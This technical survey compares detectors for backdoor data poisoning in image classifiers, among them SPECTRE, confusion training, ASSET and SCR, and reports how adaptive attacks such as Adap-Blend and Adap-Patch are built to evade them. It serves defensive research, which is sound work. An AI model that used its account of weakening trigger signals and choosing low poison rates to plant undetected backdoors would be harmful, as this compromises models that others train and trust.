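Comparing classes is harder in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and a single picture contains many classes. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted Beatrix by assigning each picture to the class that covers the most pixels, and found it ineffective on 100 clean and 100 poisoned pictures. Street scenes grouped under "road" can differ in everything else they contain, which probably makes the accepted ranges too wide to be useful.

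## The 2023 test of latent separability by adaptive attacks

All the detectors described so far need the poisoned samples of a class to differ from the clean ones in the network's internal representations. In 2018, Tran and colleagues saw this as a barrier for attackers, because anyone claiming an undetectable attack would have to show that it leaves no spectral signature or that training never creates one. In a study of latent separability released in 2022 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, Qi and colleagues tested whether attackers can get past this barrier. Earlier attacks had already made the two groups harder to tell apart, but they relied on control of the training process, whereas the attacker in this study supplies only data.

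### Why poisoned samples usually separate

Poisoned and clean samples separate as a side effect of how the network fits the wrong labels. Suppose a network adds up evidence for "speed limit" against "stop sign", counting the ordinary features of a speed-limit sign as +10 and those of a stop sign as −10. It can only label a stickered stop sign "speed limit" if the sticker counts for more than +10. If the sticker counts for +20, the stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign both total +10 and get the same label. But the stop sign reaches that total by combining a strong sticker response with stop-sign features, while the speed-limit sign produces no sticker response. The trigger signal must be large enough to override the image's other features, and only poisoned samples carry it.

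Qi and colleagues add a second explanation. Recognising a sticker has little to do with recognising road signs, so the network in effect learns two separate tasks. Training does not reward it for representing examples of both tasks in the same way.

An experiment in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) supports the idea that training on labels creates the separation. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with the patch attack from *BadNets* and, separately, with the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster under both attacks. When they trained networks on the same images without labels, the poisoned images ended up close to images of their true class.

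The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of labels, because training without labels also randomly distorted the images heavily, which damages triggers. The evidence also consists of two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which do not preserve distances. Still, the result fits both explanations and shows that clean-label poison can also form a separate group.

### Six ordinary attacks and two adaptive ones

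An attacker can design poisoned data so that the network learns a weaker trigger signal. Qi and colleagues built two adaptive attacks this way, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and compared them with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Every attack used 150 poisoned samples carrying the target label, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class.

The tests favoured the detectors in several ways. The researchers gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisoned samples. They set SCAn's threshold lower than its designers had proposed, so it would flag classes more readily. They trained networks with and without random changes to the images, and reported whichever result was better for the detector. All figures are averages over three runs. Each cell below gives the detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate.

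| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 98.0% / 4.2% | 100% / 7.1% | 99.1% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Second picture blended in | 53.8% / 4.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 96.4% / 0.2% |
| Per-image trigger (ISSBA) | 63.5% / 4.3% | 0% / 0% | 91.8% / 0.9% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Per-image trigger (Dynamic) | 87.8% / 4.3% | 30.6% / 5.3% | 62.9% / 0% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
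| Clean labels | 94.4% / 4.2% | 33.3% / 1.0% | 66.7% / 4.0% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% / 4.3% | 33.1% / 5.4% | 100% / 4.9% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3% / 4.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.2% | 6.9% / 0.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0% / 4.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.5% |

The contrast is clearest for SPECTRE, which caught at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack and almost none in the adaptive ones. Removing the same number of images at random from the target class would have caught about 4%, so SPECTRE's 0% across three runs of Adap-Patch suggests that it picked the wrong class. Against the adaptive attacks, spectral signatures caught two to three times as much poison as random removal would have, but left at least 130 of the 150 poisoned samples in place.

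The other three detectors were already unreliable against the ordinary attacks. Activation clustering missed two of these attacks completely. Several averages for activation clustering and SCAn are close to one third or two thirds, which suggests that a detector caught nearly everything in one or two of the three runs and nothing in the rest.

The attack success rates after removal and retraining measure how these misses affect the finished model. The last column is the silhouette score of the clean and poisoned samples in the target class.

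| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Second picture blended in | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| Per-image trigger (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Per-image trigger (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
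| Clean labels | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

Only the two adaptive attacks survived all four detectors, although the ordinary source-specific attack was as successful after cleaning with spectral signatures as before. Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the adaptive backdoors either. It was 91.5% or 91.6% for the models that had them and 92.0% for a model trained on clean data.

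Qi and colleagues computed silhouette scores from the true division into clean and poisoned samples, so the scores measure how separate those two groups are. In activation clustering, by contrast, the scores rate the two groups that k-means finds. The ordinary attacks scored at least 0.26 and the adaptive ones at most 0.11. But the score does not predict which detector will work. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned samples in an attack that scored 0.39, while SCAn caught all of them in one that scored 0.29.

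Two control experiments rule out the number of altered images and the choice of triggers as explanations for the adaptive attacks' lower detection rates. The detection rates count only 150 altered training images, but the adaptive attacks altered more in total, so the researchers reran the ordinary attacks with 300 altered images each. SPECTRE still caught at least 98.7% of the poison. The researchers also ran an attack with the same triggers as Adap-Patch but without the adaptive design, and SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poison.

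### What the disguise costs the attacker

Weakening the trigger signal also makes the backdoor less effective. Adap-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered inputs before any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary attack it was based on. When Qi and colleagues strengthened the disguise, the success rate fell as low as 56.5%. When they weakened it, SPECTRE detected up to 67.3% of the poisoned samples. Adap-Patch avoided most of this loss in effectiveness on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 97.5% of triggered inputs.

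The number of poisoned samples also limits the attacker. With 50 poisoned samples instead of 150, the success rate of Adap-Blend dropped to 18.1%, though Adap-Patch still reached 75.1%. Both attacks became much easier to detect as the number approached 1,000, or 2% of the training set, because the network then learns a strong trigger signal despite the disguise. This does not help a defender much, since the attacker chooses the number. A low poison rate was necessary for the evasion but not sufficient, as SPECTRE caught 84% of the poison in the ordinary blending attack even with only 50 poisoned samples.

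The disguise was also imperfect. The researchers used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best separated clean from poisoned representations, and plotted how far each sample lay from it. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks but still differed, though part of the difference could be chance. These representations have 64 dimensions, and for bell-shaped data, a boundary fitted to 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean points would put the two means about 0.7 standard deviations apart even if all the points came from the same distribution. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data alone can make the groups indistinguishable.

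### Other networks and datasets

The results vary more outside the main experiment. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with two other networks on CIFAR-10 and with two other datasets, GTSRB and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). In each cell, the first figure is for Adap-Blend and the second for Adap-Patch.

| Dataset and network | Attack success, no defence | Detection rate, spectral signatures | Detection rate, SPECTRE |
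|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 76.5%, 97.5% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 6.9%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 74.0%, 63.6% | 59.3%, 53.3% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 72.2%, 96.4% | 3.3%, 2.7% | 0%, 0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-20 | 82.2%, 63.1% | 43.0%, 74.4% | 0%, 0% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-20 | 60.8%, 85.7% | 7.1%, 14.9% | 0%, 0% |

With VGG-16, the oldest detector caught more than half of the poison while wrongly flagging about 4% of the clean images, and SPECTRE caught none. On GTSRB, spectral signatures also removed 18% and 25% of the clean images, which makes its detection rates less impressive. SPECTRE's zeros on GTSRB are weak evidence about adaptive attacks, since it also missed all the poison in three of the four ordinary attacks there. The comparison between ordinary and adaptive attacks is clearer on Imagenette, where SPECTRE caught 100% of the poison in both ordinary attacks.

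Other researchers had mixed success with the same attacks. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested them on four datasets, with 0.3% and 5% of the whole training set poisoned. At 0.3%, Adap-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on the other three datasets. At 5%, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 30.1%. Adap-Blend was more reliable, with success rates between 53.9% and 96.4%. Adap-Patch's success on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% was repeatable, with a rate of at least 71.5% in each of 15 training runs across three different target classes. Qi and colleagues, who had adjusted Adap-Patch to each dataset, reached 85.7% on Imagenette, compared with 0.6% in the later test at 0.3%. An attacker would apparently have to make similar adjustments for each new dataset.

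### What a counterexample proves

A single working attack is enough to refute the claim that poisoned samples must separate from clean ones, but not the theorems behind spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which establish that detection works if the two groups are far enough apart. The adaptive attacks show that an attacker can choose data that violates this condition. A defender cannot check the condition in advance, because measuring the distance between the groups requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

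A clean result from these detectors is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. If a detector flags 150 stop signs with the same sticker and the wrong label, a reviewer can inspect them and conclude that someone tampered with the data. If it flags nothing, the dataset may be clean, or the attacker may have designed the attack to evade the detector.

The counterexample does not show how often such attacks occur. Across the main CIFAR-10 tests, SPECTRE caught an average of 99.4% of the poison in ordinary attacks and 3.4% in adaptive ones. If one attacker in ten used an adaptive attack, SPECTRE would catch about 90% on average, and if half did, about 51%. Nobody knows the real share. It would probably rise if a regulator required one particular detector, since attackers would know which one to prepare for.

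Good results on ordinary attacks also don't show how well a defence works in typical cases. Researchers often choose benchmark attacks because earlier papers used them, and these may not reflect what real attackers do. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds from 2018 to 2025. The papers almost never included an attacker who knew the defence and rarely considered clean-label attacks. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on full-scale ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

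Separation may also fail when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applies activation clustering to speech language models, which use one shared representation for several tasks on spoken input. In one of its attacks, the poisoned samples formed no apparent cluster when plotted along the directions in which the data vary most. The work on SPECTRE showed that poisoned samples can be hard to see in such a plot and still stand out in a direction where clean data vary little, so this result is weaker evidence against separability than the failure of four detectors.

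The counterexample applies only to the detectors in the experiment. Later detectors, including confusion training, ASSET and SCR, use other signals, and researchers have tested them on one of these attacks.

### Traces outside the representations

An attack that is hard to find in the representations might still be visible elsewhere. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces of ten attacks in three places: the image, where the trigger changes the pixels; the representations; and the network's weights, where a few channels may respond unusually strongly to the trigger. They trained 76 backdoored models with different combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate, and ranked the models on each dataset by the size of their traces. The table shows average ranks for five of the attacks, from 0 for the smallest traces to 100 for the largest.

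| Attack | Image | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Slight reduction in colour detail | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Blend | 69 | 34 | 40 |
| Adap-Patch | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Clean-label attack designed to hide in the weights | 42 | 33 | 19 |

(The attackers in the second and last rows also control the training process.)

Of the ten attacks, Adap-Patch left the smallest traces in the representations, but its traces in the images and the weights were about average. No attack left the smallest traces in all three places. This held when the researchers excluded backdoors that worked less than 80% of the time, although that left only one Adap-Patch model.

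An attack that leaves small traces in one place does not necessarily leave large ones in another, and its rank in one place is mostly a poor guide to its rank in another. Traces in the representations and in the weights tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.35. Traces in the image had slightly negative correlations with those in the other two places, at −0.11 and −0.24, but both are statistically compatible with zero.

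Even within the representations, how separable the poison appears depends on the measure. In the 15 runs on CIFAR-10, the training samples of Adap-Patch had silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 models with other attacks was 0.37. These scores come from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, so they are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. The other models had far more poison, but the pasted patch and the blended picture still scored 0.36 and 0.28 at the same 0.3% rate as Adap-Patch. A second measure, which compares clean and triggered test inputs, did not distinguish Adap-Patch from the other attacks. Poison that is well hidden in the training set can therefore still produce a visible shift in the representations when the attacker uses the backdoor.

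These measurements cannot be used as a detector in their current form. All but one require the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples. The exception uses only the model's weights, but its value varied by about 17% between training runs of the same attack.

Some methods for repairing a finished model do exploit such traces without knowing the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that each of twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, including Adap-Blend, failed against at least one repair method that works on the weights. Qi and colleagues tested a method that retrains the model using a small clean dataset. It cut the success rate of Adap-Blend to 9.5% and that of Adap-Patch to 19.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 81%. Such repairs can protect the model's users, but they don't identify the poisoned samples,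 which can plant the backdoor again in the next model trained on the dataset.

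## Confusion training, ASSET and SCR

The detectors that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch defeated train a model in the ordinary way and then inspect its representations, which an attacker can influence by designing the data. Qi and colleagues, who proposed confusion training, point out that the attacker can no longer interfere once the defender has the dataset, and that the defender can train any model on it, including one that would be useless as a classifier. Confusion training and ASSET use this freedom to make a model respond differently to clean and poisoned samples. SCR, the newest of the three, keeps the ordinary model but uses trusted samples to subtract the normal content from each representation.

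### Mislabelling clean data on purpose

Confusion training removes a model's ability to classify clean images but preserves its backdoor. In the stop-sign example, the defender takes a trusted sample of clean road signs and labels a stop sign "warning" in one training step and "speed limit" in another, so the shape and colour of a sign no longer predict its label. None of the trusted signs has a sticker, so this relabelling doesn't contradict the link between the sticker and "speed limit" in the poisoned samples. The resulting model misclassifies most clean training images but still labels stickered stop signs as speed limits.

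The defender takes these steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Continue for 6,000 steps, each using a batch of suspect samples with their given labels and a batch of trusted samples with random wrong labels.
3. Rank all suspect samples by loss, keep those the model fits best, and repeat from step 1 with only these.
4. After the last round, flag the samples whose given label the model still predicts, but only in classes that appear poisoned.

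The loss in step 2 is

L = [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) ℓ(mislabelled batch)] / λ,

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and λ is 20. The mislabelled batch therefore counts 19 times as much as the suspect one.

The wrong labels change at every step because the model could memorise fixed ones. It would then fit the clean samples as well, and the defender would flag the whole dataset. The random draw excludes each image's true label, which pushes the model's accuracy on clean images below chance. With ten classes, chance accuracy would give a false-positive rate of 10%. The defender does not need labels for the trusted samples, since the model from step 1 can supply them.

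In step 3, Qi and colleagues concentrate the poison over six rounds, starting with the full dataset and ending with a hundredth of it. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them remain in the final 500, the poison rate rises from 0.3% to 30%. In step 4, the defender looks for suspicious classes by checking, as in SCAn, whether two bell-shaped groups fit a class much better than one. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took 150 minutes on one GPU, compared with 77 minutes for spectral signatures.

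### Confusion training against eleven attacks

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, with 2,000 trusted images for each dataset. As in their tests of SCAn, they kept the poison rates low, at 0.3% of the whole set for most attacks on CIFAR-10. The detection rate was at least 94.2% and the false-positive rate at most 3.5%. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the model, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time.

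The method caught 96.0% of the poison in Adap-Patch and 96.2% in Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, and 94.2% and 98.3% on GTSRB. SPECTRE caught none of the poison in either attack on GTSRB, but it caught 77.8% and 90.2% on CIFAR-10, far more than in the study that introduced the attacks. Both studies used the same poison rate, but the earlier one used a network with 270,000 parameters, while this one used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million. Qi and colleagues found that Adap-Blend's poison separates much more clearly in the larger network. They also let SPECTRE remove images from five classes instead of one. The adaptive attacks' success therefore depended partly on the defender's choices.

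Confusion training also worked on larger datasets. On ImageNet, with 1% of the 1.3 million training images poisoned, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison in each of three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues then trained a much larger model on the cleaned data, and the backdoors never worked. A developer can thus clean a dataset with a small model before paying to train a large one. On a dataset of 600,000 Windows programs, the method caught at least 99.8% of the poison in each of two attacks on a malware classifier and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean programs.

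The size of the trusted sample strongly affects the false-positive rate. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, that rate reached 21.4% on CIFAR-10, and the detection rate for Adap-Patch fell to 84.3%. Retraining still produced models with over 91% accuracy, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time. A developer might accept these results, but an auditor would find the flags hard to interpret because the method also flagged 12.5% of an unpoisoned dataset (2.2% with the larger trusted sample).

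Confusion training was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, even after Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of training those two networks.

### Two attempts to evade it

Confusion training assumes that a model can still learn the backdoor once ordinary features have stopped predicting labels. An attacker could try to break this assumption by making the backdoor depend on those features. Qi and colleagues tested this with an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger moves every image to the class after its own, so the model has to identify the true class to output the attacker's label. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, confusion training detected 86.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the backdoor worked 5.7% of the time.

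Another test used rotation of the image as the trigger, which adds nothing foreign to the picture. Again, 1% of the training set was poisoned. The method caught 83.6% of the poisoned samples with 2.8% false positives, and the attack success rate after retraining was 7.2%.

These attacks left about 67 and 82 of the 500 poisoned images in the dataset, more than most other attacks, but too few to restore the backdoor. However, both attacks already existed, and neither was designed to exploit weaknesses in confusion training. Qi and colleagues also prove that the method works for a simple linear model with two bell-shaped classes, but they offer no guarantee for deep networks and expect that stronger adaptive attacks may follow.

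*ASSET* reports that confusion training and Beatrix both failed on a clean-label attack whose faint, optimised trigger is closely tied to the ordinary features of the target class. When confusion training disrupts those features, it also weakens the backdoor, so the model fits neither the clean samples nor the poisoned ones. *ASSET* also found that confusion training needs careful tuning and that its performance varies greatly with the poison rate.

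### Opposing objectives in ASSET

ASSET (short for active separation via offset) trains a detector model to do one thing on trusted samples and the opposite on suspect ones. The basic objective is

minimise [average of L(f(x)) over trusted samples] − [average of L(f(x)) over suspect samples],

where f(x) is the list of scores the model gives to the k classes. The loss L is the variance of those scores:

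L = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

With three classes, the scores (2, 2, 2) have a variance of 0, while (6, 0, 0) have a variance of 8. Training pushes the variance down for trusted images and up for suspect images. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the trusted ones, so the two pushes roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images receive only the upward push and end up with a high loss.

Computing the variance requires no labels, so ASSET can search unlabelled data. When the suspect data have labels, the second part of the objective uses the ordinary classification loss instead, because it separates the groups faster.

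This basic version fails in two situations. If there is very little poison, the training steps on suspect data mostly affect clean images. If a backdoor takes a long time to learn, the model has time to memorise which images are trusted and which are suspect, and the clean suspect images also get a high loss. Both problems would disappear if the second push acted only on poisoned samples, so ASSET adds an inner loop that selects likely ones:

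1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data, to supply features.
2. Take a training step that lowers the detector's loss on a batch of trusted samples.
3. Using the features from step 1, train a very small network to output 0 for the trusted batch and 1 for a suspect batch.
4. Select the suspect samples to which the small network most confidently assigns a 1.
5. Take a training step that raises the detector's loss on the selected samples, and repeat from step 2.
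6. Compute the detector's final loss for every suspect sample and flag the outliers.

Step 3 uses the same cancellation as the outer objective. Clean samples appear in both batches with opposite labels, which keeps the small network's predictions for them uncertain, while poisoned samples appear only with label 1.

For step 6, ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags every sample that is extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender therefore does not have to guess how many samples are poisoned, but the method assumes that at most half the dataset is.

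*ASSET* gives a theoretical reason why a good detector should exist. The lowest possible error rate for telling apart two equally common groups of samples is ½(1 − D), where D is the total variation distance between their distributions. D is 1 when the groups never overlap, so a perfect detector exists whenever poisoned samples are unlike any clean sample. The argument does not provide a way to find that detector, and the guarantee does not hold if the trigger also occurs naturally in clean data.

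### Three ways to train, 56 attack settings

*ASSET* compared ASSET with seven other detectors, including spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE, Beatrix and confusion training. The comparison covers 56 attack settings and three ways of training a model. ASSET used 1,000 trusted images without labels. (*ASSET* describes confusion training as needing 2,000 labelled ones, but Qi and colleagues also ran it with fewer and without labels.)

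In supervised learning, where a developer trains a model from scratch on labelled data, ASSET was the only detector that caught the clean-label attack with the optimised trigger. The other detectors also did poorly when the poison rate was very low or very high, for example 0.05% or 20% of the whole set.

In self-supervised learning, a model learns general features from unlabelled images, for example by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. The developer then fits a last layer on a small labelled dataset. The attacker poisons the unlabelled images. Most older detectors score one class at a time, so they need adapting to unlabelled data, and even then none caught more than 26% of the poison on average. Confusion training cannot run on this data because it compares predictions with given labels. The ASSET abstract reports an average detection rate 69.3% above the best rival's.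 This must mean percentage points, since a relative gain would leave ASSET below 44%.

In transfer learning, the developer starts with an existing model and adjusts it on a smaller labelled dataset, which the attacker has poisoned. All the detectors can run in this setting, but those that use representations are much less effective. The existing model learned its features before it was trained on any poisoned samples, and further training separates those samples from the clean ones less than training from scratch would. ASSET beat the next-best detector by 33.2 points.

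### Learning the backdoor to find the poison

Confusion training and ASSET both need trusted samples. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that a realistic defender has no such samples and no way to choose a detection threshold by hand. They classify ASSET as needing clean data but not a manual threshold.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, avoid both with a method called HARVEY. It relies on the observation that networks usually learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones. Earlier defences used this to collect clean samples and train a trustworthy model on them. HARVEY instead trains a model that knows the backdoor and little else, and uses it to find the poison:

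1. Train a model briefly on all the data and treat the half with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Train a new model on the suspect half, then make it unlearn the other half by raising its loss there.
3. Use this model to divide the whole dataset again, take the best-fitted half of the new suspect group, and repeat step 2 with it over many rounds.
4. Divide the final suspect group once more with the model from the first round, and return the samples with a high loss to the clean data.
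5. Train the final model on the clean data.

HARVEY divides the samples using the loss C(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. The threshold is C/2, so HARVEY treats a sample as poisoned if p is above one half. Step 4 is necessary because a model that has learned only the backdoor tends to assign every image to the target class. It therefore fits the clean images of that class along with the poisoned images, whereas the first-round model can still separate them.

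Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on six attacks, and after the clean-up none succeeded more than 2% of the time. But the poison rates were high, at 10% of the whole dataset for the dirty-label attacks and at least half of the target class for the clean-label one. At a 10% rate, the half of CIFAR-10 that HARVEY first treats as suspect can contain up to 20% poison. With the 150 poisoned images of the adaptive attacks, that half could contain at most 0.6%, which would give HARVEY much less poison to work with.

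The adaptive attacks may also violate the assumption that poison is easy to learn. Qi and colleagues tested an older defence, anti-backdoor learning, which isolates the samples a model learns fastest. Adap-Blend still succeeded 95.1% of the time and Adap-Patch 99.9%. Qi and colleagues explain that both attacks give some triggered images their correct labels, which makes the link between trigger and target class harder to learn. HARVEY's repeated rounds might overcome this, but the six attacks in its main evaluation included neither.

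### Subtracting what trusted images can explain

Semantic counterfactual residualization (SCR) approximates an image's representation using a mixture of trusted images from the same class. The residual is the part that the mixture can't reproduce. A single large residual may come from an unusual but clean image, so SCR searches for a shift that many residuals share.

For a suspect image with representation h, SCR finds the weighted average of same-class trusted representations h₁, h₂, … that comes closest to it. It chooses the weights αⱼ to minimise

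‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The second term discourages solutions that rely on only one or two trusted images. The residual is r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ.

In the toy example from the first section, suppose four trusted speed-limit signs are at (3, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1). Their weighted averages fill the diamond between those points. Without the λ term, a real sign at (2.4, 1.8) has a residual of zero because it lies inside the diamond. A stickered stop sign at (6, 6) lies outside. The nearest point of the diamond is (2.5, 2.5), so the residual is (3.5, 3.5). The second stop sign has the same residual, the kind of shared shift SCR is designed to find.

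For each class, SCR then fits a mixture of two bell-shaped groups to the residuals:

(1 − π) N(0, I) + π N(u, I).

The first group is centred at zero, where clean residuals should lie. The second is centred at u, the shared shift, and makes up a fraction π of the class. For each class, SCR divides the length of u by the square root of the number of dimensions. It flags a class if this value exceeds the median across classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.

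Within a flagged class, each sample's score is the length of its residual along u. The threshold comes from the scores of the trusted samples, each reconstructed from the others. With 30 trusted samples per class, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean score, and only 1% of clean samples should exceed it.

In practice many more do. When Yang and colleagues removed the class screen and applied the threshold to every class, SCR flagged about half of all clean images. They explain that SCR fits the direction u to the suspect samples. Even in a clean class, u follows chance patterns in those samples, which raises their scores but not those of the trusted samples. The screen keeps the threshold from being applied to clean classes, but the threshold is still miscalibrated in a flagged class. In the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, SCR flagged 5.9% of the clean images.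 If all of these were in the target class, they made up more than half of it.

Yang and colleagues changed one part of SCR at a time. Each cell in the table gives the resulting average detection rate and false-positive rate.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtract the mean of the trusted images | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
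| Subtract the nearest trusted image | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Score by the residual's total length | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
| No class screen | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Reconstructing each image individually matters most on datasets with many classes. The default of 30 trusted images per class is 6% of a typical class, which adds up to 3,000 labelled images for the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. Detection was worse with very small trusted samples, and the detection rate levelled off at about 30 images per class. Unlike confusion training, SCR worked about equally well with all four networks tested, including VGG-16, with average detection rates of at least 98.9%.

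### Nine detectors on three datasets

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, four of which this report has not yet described. PSBD measures how a model's predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off. FLARE selects informative features from several layers, and AGPD uses gradients of the activations. SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a model trained in a way that strengthens its response to triggers.

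The comparison covers twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets, because three clean-label attacks did not work well enough there. Each cell gives the average detection rate and false-positive rate over ten runs of every attack. The number in brackets is how many attacks the detector missed. Yang and colleagues count an attack as missed if its detection rate is below 80%.

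| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% (3) | 54.8% / 2.5% (5) | 53.0% / 4.1% (4) |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0% (7) | 65.9% / 0% (3) | 65.7% / 0% (3) |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% (4) | 37.4% / 3.7% (7) | 53.7% / 10.6% (5) |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% (7) | 52.7% / 1.1% (4) | 33.3% / 0.3% (6) |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% (4) | 43.3% / 0.2% (5) | 63.9% / 15.8% (3) |
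| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% (2) | 62.0% / 1.3% (4) | 87.0% / 1.2% (1) |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% (2) | 65.6% / 0.6% (3) | 66.1% / 0.3% (6) |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% (5) | 68.8% / 5.1% (5) | 77.8% / 5.0% (4) |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% (0) | 99.9% / 0.4% (0) | 99.8% / 0.2% (0) |

SCR's lowest detection rate for any attack was 98.2%, while every other detector missed at least one attack on each dataset. After removal and retraining, the attack success rate averaged 0.08% on CIFAR-100 and 0.12% on Tiny ImageNet. When SCAn found the right class, it caught at least 90% of the poison with practically no false alarms, so its flags would be better evidence of an attack than SCR's. The comparison does not include ASSET.

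The rows for Adap-Blend are the most relevant to an attacker who tries to avoid detection:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned | Tiny ImageNet, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 90.4% / 21.5% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
| SCAn | Wrong class | Wrong class | Wrong class |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 3.7% | 13.6% / 3.8% | 7.0% / 5.3% |
| FLARE | 1.0% / 9.9% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 0% / 0.5% |
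| AGPD | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| Confusion training | 0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 0.4% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.0% / 5.0% | 78.6% / 5.1% | 29.3% / 5.0% |
| SCR | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

SPECTRE's 83.4% on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the 6.9% in the original study of the attack. Yang and colleagues used 500 poisoned images instead of 150, and Adap-Blend becomes easier to detect as that number grows. They also used the larger network and gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images.

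On CIFAR-100, SPECTRE had the same extra information but caught only 17.2%. The poisoned share of the target class explains this better than the attack's disguise, since SPECTRE caught only 20.2% in the ordinary blending attack at the same poison rate. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, so poisoning 1% of the whole set adds another 500 to the target class, and half of that class is then poisoned. The published rates imply that SPECTRE flagged about 86 poisoned images and 416 clean ones. Its robust estimate is meant to describe a clean majority, but this class had none, and the clean images became the outliers. SCR avoids the problem because it uses trusted samples to identify which of the two groups is clean.

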